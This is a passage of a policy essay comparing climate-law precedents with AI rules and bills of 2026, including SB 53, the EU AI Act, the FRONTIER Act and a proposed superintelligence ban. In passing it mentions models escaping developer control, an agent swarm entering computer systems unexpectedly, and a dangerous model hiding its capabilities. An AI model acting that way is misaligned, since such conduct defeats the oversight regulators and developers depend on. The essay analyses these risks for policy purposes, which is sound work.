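| 1990 | Not yet established |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible influence |
| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming (more than 66%) |
| 2007 | Very likely (more than 90%) |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (more than 95%) |
| 2021 | Unequivocal |

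A government that demanded 95% certainty before acting on climate change would have waited until 2013, when the world was emitting over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than in 1990. The early climate warnings were right, but such warnings can be wrong. The European ministers who held up GM crops also acted before they were certain, and most of the evidence since then has contradicted their concerns.

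### Unlikely extremes

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the most likely outcome should not decide climate policy. He inferred from 22 studies a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming, which he thought would cause human welfare to collapse. Rendall traces the debate that followed.

Weitzman called his formal result the *dismal theorem*. Scientists have limited data, so they are unsure how much warming to expect and also how far the truth might lie from their best guess. The second kind of uncertainty gives the distribution a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose that the probability of a disaster of size *y* falls in proportion to 1/*y*⁴, while the harm grows in proportion to e^(2*y*), because each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. A disaster's contribution to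 the expected harm is the product of the two:

- At *y* = 1 it is about 7.
- At *y* = 5 it is about 35.
- At *y* = 10 it is about 48,500.

The products of probability and harm keep growing as disasters get larger, so the expected harm has no limit, and society should apparently pay almost anything to make the extremes less likely. With a bell curve, the probability would fall so fast that disasters beyond a certain size would add very little to the expected harm.

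Nordhaus replied that a catastrophe on this scale requires several improbable things at once. The climate would have to be unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage unusually high, and scientists and governments still complacent as the danger signs mounted. He also thought anyone who took infinite losses seriously would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about every conceivable disaster, and might start wars to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the distant future.

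Nordhaus was right to reject an infinite expected loss, though Rendall doubts that Weitzman meant it literally. Later evidence has made the highest temperatures look less likely. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by between 2 and 5°C. But Weitzman's argument doesn't depend on an infinite loss or twenty degrees of warming. A 5% chance of losing everything is a bigger expected loss than a 95% chance of losing 3% of the world's income, so a government that plans only for the likeliest case can leave out most of the expected loss.

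Rendall uses the Iraq war to show why officials should not simply act on the theory they find most convincing. In the example, a US senator in 2003 thinks there is a 40% chance that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction and will use them, a 30% chance that he has them but other countries can deter him, and a 30% chance that he has none and other countries can keep him from getting them. If she acts on the most likely theory, she votes for war, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that peace is the better choice. An official who bases AI policy on her favorite expert's estimate makes the same mistake, whether the expert is Hinton or LeCun.

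Nordhaus's point about danger signs is the hardest to apply to AI. Warming takes decades, so governments can tighten their rules as the evidence comes in. Forecasters disagree about whether there would be similar warning with AI.

### What American courts have required

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, objected that nobody had proved that exhaust fumes harmed anyone, since people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order by five votes to four.

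Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that people are in danger before they come to harm, and that a less likely harm can count as a danger if it would be worse. The break-even probability rests on the same trade-off between likelihood and severity. He wrote that judges would not "demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" from an expert agency working at the frontiers of science under a precautionary law. Between 1976 and 1980 refiners used less lead in gasoline, and the average amount in Americans' blood fell by 37%, which suggests that the Environmental Protection Agency had been right that people were absorbing lead from exhaust.

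In 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a precautionary limit on benzene in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) knew that benzene caused leukemia at high doses, assumed that no dose was safe, and cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1. In the *Benzene* case, Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices who struck down the new limit, said that OSHA must first find a significant risk of harm at the existing limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well think that a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from gasoline fumes is. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could err on the side of protection when it interpreted its data.

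Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the Supreme Court's demand for more evidence of benzene's risk put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. OSHA then estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and in 1987 it reimposed the limit it had chosen in 1978. The Court's demand produced better evidence, but workers remained under the old limit for nine years.

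The median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, about one in 260, would easily count as significant by Stevens's examples. The founders' one in 10,000 falls in the wide gap between his examples of significant and insignificant risks. But Stevens also wanted the agency to support its number with substantial evidence. OSHA could study workers who had died of leukemia, while an AI regulator would have only forecasts, some experiments and the incidents so far. The regulator would have a better chance under *Ethyl*. The judges in the two cases were interpreting different laws, so legislators who write an AI law can choose either standard.

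In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the people who feared the danger sued the regulator. The EPA had refused in 2003 to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles, partly because the science was still developing. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey 2026) explains that the agency could refuse to act only if it determined that the gases did not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. It could not refuse just because it preferred a different policy. A law like this makes officials justify leaving companies alone, so it would suit the nurse who fears AI much better than the founders.

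### The endangerment finding and its repeal

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that, in the EPA administrator's judgment, contribute to pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted that wording in 1977, after the decision in *Ethyl*. In December 2009, under President Obama, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases met the test. This *endangerment finding* became the basis for the agency's limits on greenhouse gas emissions from cars and trucks.

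Companies and several states challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and lost in the federal appeals court in 2012. The judges held that the agency could rely on assessments such as the IPCC's and did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it considered a scientific question. The challengers had a chance to contest the evidence, which the Massachusetts courts did not give Henning Jacobson when he was prosecuted for refusing vaccination.

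In 2025 the second Trump administration used the same powers to attack the finding. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run an oilfield services company, recruited five scientists known for doubting mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that many models exaggerate the warming, that it may do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that American cuts would have undetectably small effects. In August 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding. One of its alternative arguments was that there was "insufficient reliable information" to support the finding. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this argument relied heavily on a draft by the five scientists.

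The law leaves the judgment to whoever runs the EPA, so the procedure that bound skeptical companies in 2009 could have made the skeptics' estimate official. Two things hindered this. The National Academies published a report concluding that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Environmental groups also sued over the five-member panel, and in January 2026 a federal court declared that the panel had broken the rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance for outside advisers, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

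The EPA then changed its argument in the final rule. EPA (2026) withdrew the finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, but said its conclusion held "irrespective of how ongoing scientific debates are ultimately resolved". It argued that Congress had never given it power over global pollution, and that the standards were futile because even eliminating all greenhouse gases from American vehicles would change temperatures by less than the margin of error. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* reported that the agency called the repeal a matter of interpreting a statute, and so outside the National Academies' field.

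Kranz and colleagues answer that the futility argument is itself a scientific conclusion, because it treats the emissions as too small to matter. In terms of the break-even formula, the EPA had stopped arguing about the probability of harm and now claimed that *r*, the share of the risk that the rule removes, was close to zero. The trouble with this argument is that almost anyone can use it. The agency calculated in 2009 that American vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gases. About 23 sources of that size would account for all the world's emissions, and each could be dismissed as negligible. A developer whose model adds a little to the total risk from AI could make the same argument.

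The EPA has a better argument about who should decide. Congress had not debated climate change when it wrote the vehicle provision decades ago, and Waldron's argument that people should accept a lost vote is weak when nobody voted on the question. But in 2007 the Supreme Court thought that Congress had deliberately used broad language so that the law would not become obsolete as science advanced. Congress voted neither to adopt limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2009 nor to remove them in 2026.

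Health groups, 24 states and many cities have challenged the repeal in the same appeals court. In April 2026 the judges postponed the main written arguments until they had dealt with preliminary motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects that the court is stalling so that a Democratic president can reverse it in 2029. In July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day halt, complaining that the EPA had replaced the five scientists' work with new calculations that the public never had a chance to examine (Menton, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, 2026). By mid-August the judges had neither decided the motions nor set a timetable, according to a post of the same title on the climate-skeptic site Watts Up With That? (2026). With the case at that stage, a Supreme Court ruling before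 2028 looks unlikely. The repeal stands unless judges suspend or overturn it.

The administration also planned to repeal the limits on power plants, but the White House had been reviewing that rule since May, and a Supreme Court case may explain the delay (Chemnick, 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*). The city of Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damage, and the Court scheduled argument for October 5, 2026. The Justice Department sided with the companies on the ground that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases, which is an awkward argument to make while planning to repeal the EPA's limits. If the EPA has no such power and state courts may not hear the claims either, neither regulation nor liability would protect the people harmed. Anyone who prefers liability to AI rules, as Mark Zuckerberg does,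 should have to show that the lawsuits could go ahead.

### Sincere and strategic doubt

Companies encouraged some public doubt about climate science as a business strategy. In 1995 technical advisers to the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, drafted a primer for its members. They wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established and that contrarian theories offered no convincing argument against it. The coalition kept telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on. That history is one reason Casper and colleagues distrust companies that ask for more evidence about AI.

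In *Should we tolerate climate denial?*, the philosopher Catriona McKinnon (2016) uses "denial" only for deliberate and deceptive misrepresentation of the science, which excludes minority views within the normal range of scientific disagreement. Liberals who want to stop tolerating denial have a heavy burden of proof because denial is speech, though she suspects that the burden is lighter than it looks. By her definition, someone who sincerely rejects the risk estimate isn't a denier. A company that privately accepts the estimate has a much weaker objection to precautionary rules, since it cannot complain that they rest on a premise it rejects.

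In *The Ethics of Inquiry, Scientific Belief, and Public Discourse*, Lawrence Torcello also criticizes doubters who may be sincere. He starts from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who suspects his ship is unsound, talks himself out of his worries and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. The owner believes the ship is safe, but he has no right to believe it on the evidence he has.

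Torcello argues that people without expertise should defer to a settled scientific consensus when they speak publicly about policy. He calls refusing to do so *pseudoskepticism*, the mistaken assumption that doubt is always rational, even when there is already good reason to accept a claim. He exempts scientists who are testing a minority view, but says they should make clear what most of their colleagues think. Where experts disagree, he follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell and asks laypeople to stay agnostic.

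Deferring to experts settles fewer questions than Torcello's examples suggest. Climate scientists agree about the cause of the warming, but they have no special authority over the discount rate. In 1990, a campaigner who followed Torcello's advice would have had to stay agnostic about whether people were warming the planet. She could still have argued for a treaty, since Article 3.3 asks governments to act on serious threats before they are certain. A layperson who is agnostic about AI risk can support precaution in the same way.

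Regulators also have to decide how to account for a firm's financial interest in the answer. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and its maker would deny the danger 95% of the time if it were real and 99% of the time if it weren't. A denial should lower her estimate only to 9.6%, because she would probably have heard it either way. An admission would be five times as likely if the danger were real, so it should raise her estimate to about 36%.

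A company's self-interested denial of risk is almost worthless as evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. Regulators should give little weight to the company's assertions and full weight to any data and arguments they can check. Warnings from AI companies are weaker evidence than ordinary admissions against interest, because a company such as Anthropic may gain from rules that hurt its rivals. The same caution applies to officials, including an energy secretary from the oil industry who picks the scientists.

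Companies' private actions are better evidence of what they believe than their public statements. In 2015 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that engineers planning a gas project off Nova Scotia in the 1990s, for a group that included Mobil and Shell, had allowed for half a meter of sea level rise from global warming. A regulator who can't tell whether AI founders are sincere can ask for similar evidence, such as their internal risk estimates and records of the precautions they take with their own models.

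### A field without a temperature record

Experts have no consensus on AI risk for a layperson to defer to, so a government that called Yann LeCun a denier would be misusing the word by both McKinnon's and Torcello's standards. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun is more like the one between Weitzman and Nordhaus, who accepted the same basic science but disagreed about unlikely, extreme outcomes.

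Even in 1990, climate science was better established than the study of AI catastrophe is now. Physicists had known since the 19th century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated in 1896 how much doubling its concentration would warm the Earth. Each later year of temperature readings tested the theory. As Narayanan and Kapoor complain, nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

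AI policy could adopt the IPCC's way of working more easily than it could match the IPCC's certainty. Government delegates, including those of oil exporters, approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so a government that later rejects the findings has usually already accepted them. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Such a panel can separate what researchers have measured from what they expect, and report how much they disagree about each. Until the panel has more measurements to report, the 1992 climate convention is a closer model for AI law than the 2010 vehicle standards, because it made governments collect and publish the figures that later rules would need.

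## AI rules and the developers who object to them

The AI rules in force in late 2026 require about as much as the 1992 climate convention did. Companies must write and publish plans and report accidents, but no American statute specifies when the government may stop a dangerous model. Bills before the US Congress would fill that gap, and one would ban the most advanced systems outright.

### The White House accord

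Some of the best-known skeptics have signed the mildest of these commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Each company is to have an internal team and an auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

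The accord does not depend on any estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Its controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which the swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had already done. Jensen Huang could therefore sign for Nvidia while still putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%.

Trump had a point when he called the accord "morally binding". A person who makes a promise has a moral reason to keep it even if she later sees no use in it, so Huang and Mark Zuckerberg now have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on the risk estimate. That reason is weaker if they signed under pressure, and they may have, since the government had suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models three months earlier. The promise doesn't bind the founders, who didn't sign the accord.

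Under the accord, nobody has to prove anything to the government, and each company writes the controls its auditor will check. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary could write controls that are easy to meet, and the auditor could truthfully report that they work.

Another federal arrangement is harder to contest because few people have seen it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models, and in September the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish that framework. Even on Nozick's view of the state, the founders would have a right to see a procedure before the government used it on them.

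### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. An earlier version of the New York bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that part removed. Illinois has a similar law.

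California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That is a much smaller harm than human extinction, the harm in dispute. Even superforecasters think an AI-driven disaster on roughly that scale is likely by 2050. A developer who finds talk of extinction absurd can therefore still accept the law's premise.

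Under SB 53, California doesn't have to show that any particular model is dangerous, because the duties depend on the developer's size. A skeptical developer's best objection is that the state makes it write about a risk it doesn't believe in. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law, which required social media companies to describe how they moderated content such as hate speech, because it probably compelled speech. SB 53 is easier to defend because each developer chooses its own risk thresholds. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer that had looked into the matter could publish its opinion that its model is harmless.

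### Europe's duties and Meta's refusal

The EU's AI Act requires more than disclosure. Since August 2025 the makers of models with "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model.

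The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52 the developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. It could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, where the *Pfizer* test would help it if the feared harm rested on conjecture.

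In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta was objecting to officials adding duties that legislators had not voted for, and it could have done so while accepting every warning about AI. The Act still binds Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies.

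### Two ways to stop a model

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending in a House committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with harm about as large as in SB 53. The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem beforehand and could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". A final order would last at most 90 days, although the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. A court could overturn a final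 order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Three months later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its threshold is again more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce Department could not issue an order itself but would have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to consider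 how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

Both bills require evidence that a particular model poses an imminent danger before the government can stop a company, so someone's estimate that AI has a 3% chance of ending humanity this century would not be enough. The founders are well placed to dispute that evidence. The nurse who fears a catastrophe has more to object to than they do. If the most dangerous model is also good at hiding what it can do, the evidence may arrive too late. Anthropic's draft would also require her government to win a lawsuit before stopping a company.

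Another part of the FRONTIER Act does depend on the disputed probability. Licensed evaluators would assess whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a life is valued at $1 million. When the worst accident would kill 100,000 people, the model passes if the chance of that accident is below 50%. When the worst outcome is extinction, the model passes only if the chance is below one in 160,000. A model that the founders themselves gave a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would fail.

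Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the result would depend on whose judgment the evaluator trusted. The Commerce Department would license evaluators after reviewing their methods, so an official few voters have heard of could in effect choose the estimate. It would then be hard to claim that the founders had lost the argument over the estimate in a vote.

### The proposed ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has no comparable threshold of harm. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules. Individuals could face 20 years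 in prison, and companies could face dissolution.

The summary gives no probability, but the ban makes sense only to someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is substantial, or who puts an enormous value on avoiding it. Once a system met the definition, its developer would have no way to show that it was safe. The founders could contest only whether the system met the definition. The first half of that definition is so broad that *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. The sponsors could reply that a ban must take effect well before a catastrophe, because a government may be unable to enforce it afterward. Even so, people who face prison for continuing prohibited work should be able to tell what is prohibited.

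The pause has a clearer end than waiting for experts to agree would. But when it ends depends on Congress creating and funding an agency and on officials finishing the rules, and a developer cannot speed up any of these steps.

### The precedents beside AI

The table sets the AI rules beside the main halt or standard from each of the three earlier disputes.

| | Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | EU halt on GM crops, 1999–2004 | US vehicle emission limits after the 2009 finding | AI rules, December 2026 |
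|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Divided, with estimates up to 40 million-fold apart | Most scientific bodies found no unusual danger | Near-unanimous on the cause, divided on the damage | Divided, with most survey answers between 0% and 70% |
| Who imposed the rule | The White House | Five governments that blocked approvals | The Environmental Protection Agency | State legislatures and the EU; the federal accord is voluntary |
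| Burden of proof | On researchers who wanted an exemption | On the seed company | On the agency | On the developer in the EU; on the government in both blocking bills |
| Time limit | Until a review ended | Until labeling rules existed | None | None in the laws; 45 or 90 days for FRONTIER Act orders |
| Exemptions | Urgent health or security work | Crops already approved, though some countries banned them | Small manufacturers at first | Smaller developers |
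| Appeal | To the funding agency | To the WTO and EU courts | To federal courts | To American and EU courts |
| Outcome | Case-by-case review, then a wider halt in 2025 | Approvals resumed, but few farmers planted the crops | Repeal in 2026, now in court | Undecided |

The gain-of-function pause looks like the closest precedent for AI rules because experts were split and the harm could have been global. But the US government stopped those experiments by withholding grants, whereas AI companies raise their money from investors and customers. The government could put conditions on its own AI contracts, but a developer with millions of private customers could do without those contracts. A pause on AI could also delay products that people use every day.

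Skeptics can fairly cite GM crops as a warning that halts can continue after the reasons for them are gone. But scientific bodies had cleared the crops, while AI researchers still disagree about the risks. Developers also keep changing a model after its release, whereas a maize variety stays much the same after its trials. The FRONTIER Act accounts for these changes by extending an order to modified versions of the same model.

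AI regulators lack the decades of measurements that climate regulators had, but their decisions could also change with elections. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether a model is dangerous. An election could therefore replace an official who accepts the risk estimate with one who doubts it, as happened at the Environmental Protection Agency, or the reverse.

### Rules written by the firms that accept the estimate

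Some AI companies are asking for rules on their own products, whereas oil and car companies mostly resisted climate rules, and rivals suspect their motives. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The economist Bruce Yandle had described a similar pattern in 1983, in which Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers profited from them.

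The suspicion is reasonable because the cost of paperwork doesn't shrink with the size of the firm. Suppose audits and reports cost $10 million a year. A firm that barely reached the FRONTIER Act's threshold for audits, with $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would pay $30 million in that time, or 60% of its revenue. A firm with $5 billion of revenue over the same period would pay 0.6%. Defenders of the audits can reply that a firm able to spend $1 billion on AI can afford another 3%, and that firms below the threshold are exempt.

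Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a more specific complaint. A company that runs its model on its own computers can comply with an order by switching it off, but nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and people who knowingly act together with it, but not a stranger who runs a copy alone. A regulator worried about an open model would therefore want to act before its release, when there is the least evidence. The bill also treats publishing a model as a change that may call for a new risk assessment. These burdens arise because the government can order a private model shut down but can't undo a release, and they would exist even if no rival had asked for them. But they would also help companies that keep their models private, which is a good reason not to let those companies write the details.

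The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and American law protects companies that ask the government for rules. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors.

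If developers instead agreed among themselves to delay their models, courts would probably not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that an engineering society could not justify an agreement not to compete on price by arguing that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe bridges. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance.

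Legislation at least gives rivals and customers a hearing, which is a good argument for it. It doesn't prevent regulatory capture, because a company can still draft the law. The best test of whether companies seek rules that favor them is which rules they have supported. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is hard to explain if large firms just want barriers against small ones. Anthropic's draft would restrain skeptical rivals less than the bill that Obernolte and Trahan wrote.

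Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft bill make the opposite complaint. Hashim quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act would, and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. At no point would it let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

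Capture can weaken a rule as easily as it can burden competitors, and skeptical firms can capture a regulator too. Capture also doesn't show whether the risk estimate is correct, just as bootleggers' support for the law did not weaken the Baptists' case against drinking.

### Features that might satisfy a skeptic

Measurable triggers are the easiest feature to defend. A founder can work out whether his model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he can't accuse an official of choosing that number to punish him. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, far below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. That protects small developers from a rule that expands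 to cover them, but it could also leave the government monitoring the wrong models.

Expiry dates address the fear that a halt will never end. Under the FRONTIER Act, a halt lasting a year would require a final order and at least three renewals, each with written reasons based on the facts at the time. But renewal can become routine. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 45 years. An order can also lapse while the danger remains if officials miss the renewal deadline.

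Independent review matters most to a developer who thinks the regulator has already made up her mind. The FRONTIER Act offers less of it than first appears, because an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, and courts can't review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's draft gives the developer a judge who owes the government no deference. But that judge may know little about AI, and she would have to choose between the views of experts such as Hinton and LeCun without a democratic mandate.

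Outside evaluators can supply the knowledge that judges lack, if they are independent. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators who register with the government but don't need a license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

Good evidence supports his worry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust when 59% were. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the reports became far more accurate and the plants polluted less. The White House accord lets each company choose its auditor.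 The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be independent of the industry, but it would also shield them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason to be careful.

Compensation would answer the complaint that the founders bear the cost of everyone else's uncertainty. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders provides none, and the founders would probably have little success claiming it under the Constitution. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to payment. A private party seeking an injunction in an American court usually has to put up money to compensate the other side if the injunction proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt. Congress could remove that exemption for AI orders and cap the amount. The founders would still have to prove that a stopped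 model was safe, and payment could reward developers for starting projects that they expect the government to halt.

Duties to produce evidence would help most if the evidence could change the rule. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require incident reports, and a run of alarming ones would strengthen the case for harsher measures. A run of uneventful years would do little for a skeptic, because neither law specifies what finding would reduce the burden. The founders could fairly object that the evidence is more likely to tighten the rules than to loosen them. Legislators could address this by stating in advance which test results would do each. Secrecy also weakens these duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would see assessment reports only after developers had removed trade secrets and other sensitive details, and nobody could use freedom-of-information law to get the full versions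 from the government.

### A duty to regulate under international law

So far the question has been whether a government may bind a developer who rejects the risk estimate. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments must regulate AI. They hold that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life in human rights law obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. From this they conclude that states must reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody knows its probability.

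Courts have moved some way towards requiring precaution. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take care to prevent serious harm to the climate, and that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay. But the World Trade Organization panel that ruled on GM crops declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of law. Governments also don't act as if they owed such a duty for AI. In September 2026 all 20 members of the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed nonbinding principles that discourage new AI regulators. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20 Research Group, 2026), a text from the same day, opens with the promise of "a new era of industry".

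The argument also depends on a very weak factual premise, which Druzin and colleagues state as general agreement among experts that the risk is above zero. Almost any new technology has some chance of causing a disaster, so a duty triggered by any risk above zero would cover far too much. A higher threshold would again require deciding whose estimate to use. The right to life doesn't settle that question, because a patient who would die while a pause delayed a cure has that right too. At most, the duty would require a government to take reasonable care, and a testing law might meet that requirement as well as a ban would.

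If national courts accepted the duty, the nurse could use it. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges took that figure from targets that climate scientists and governments had broadly accepted. A court ordering a government to act on AI would have no such agreed figure.
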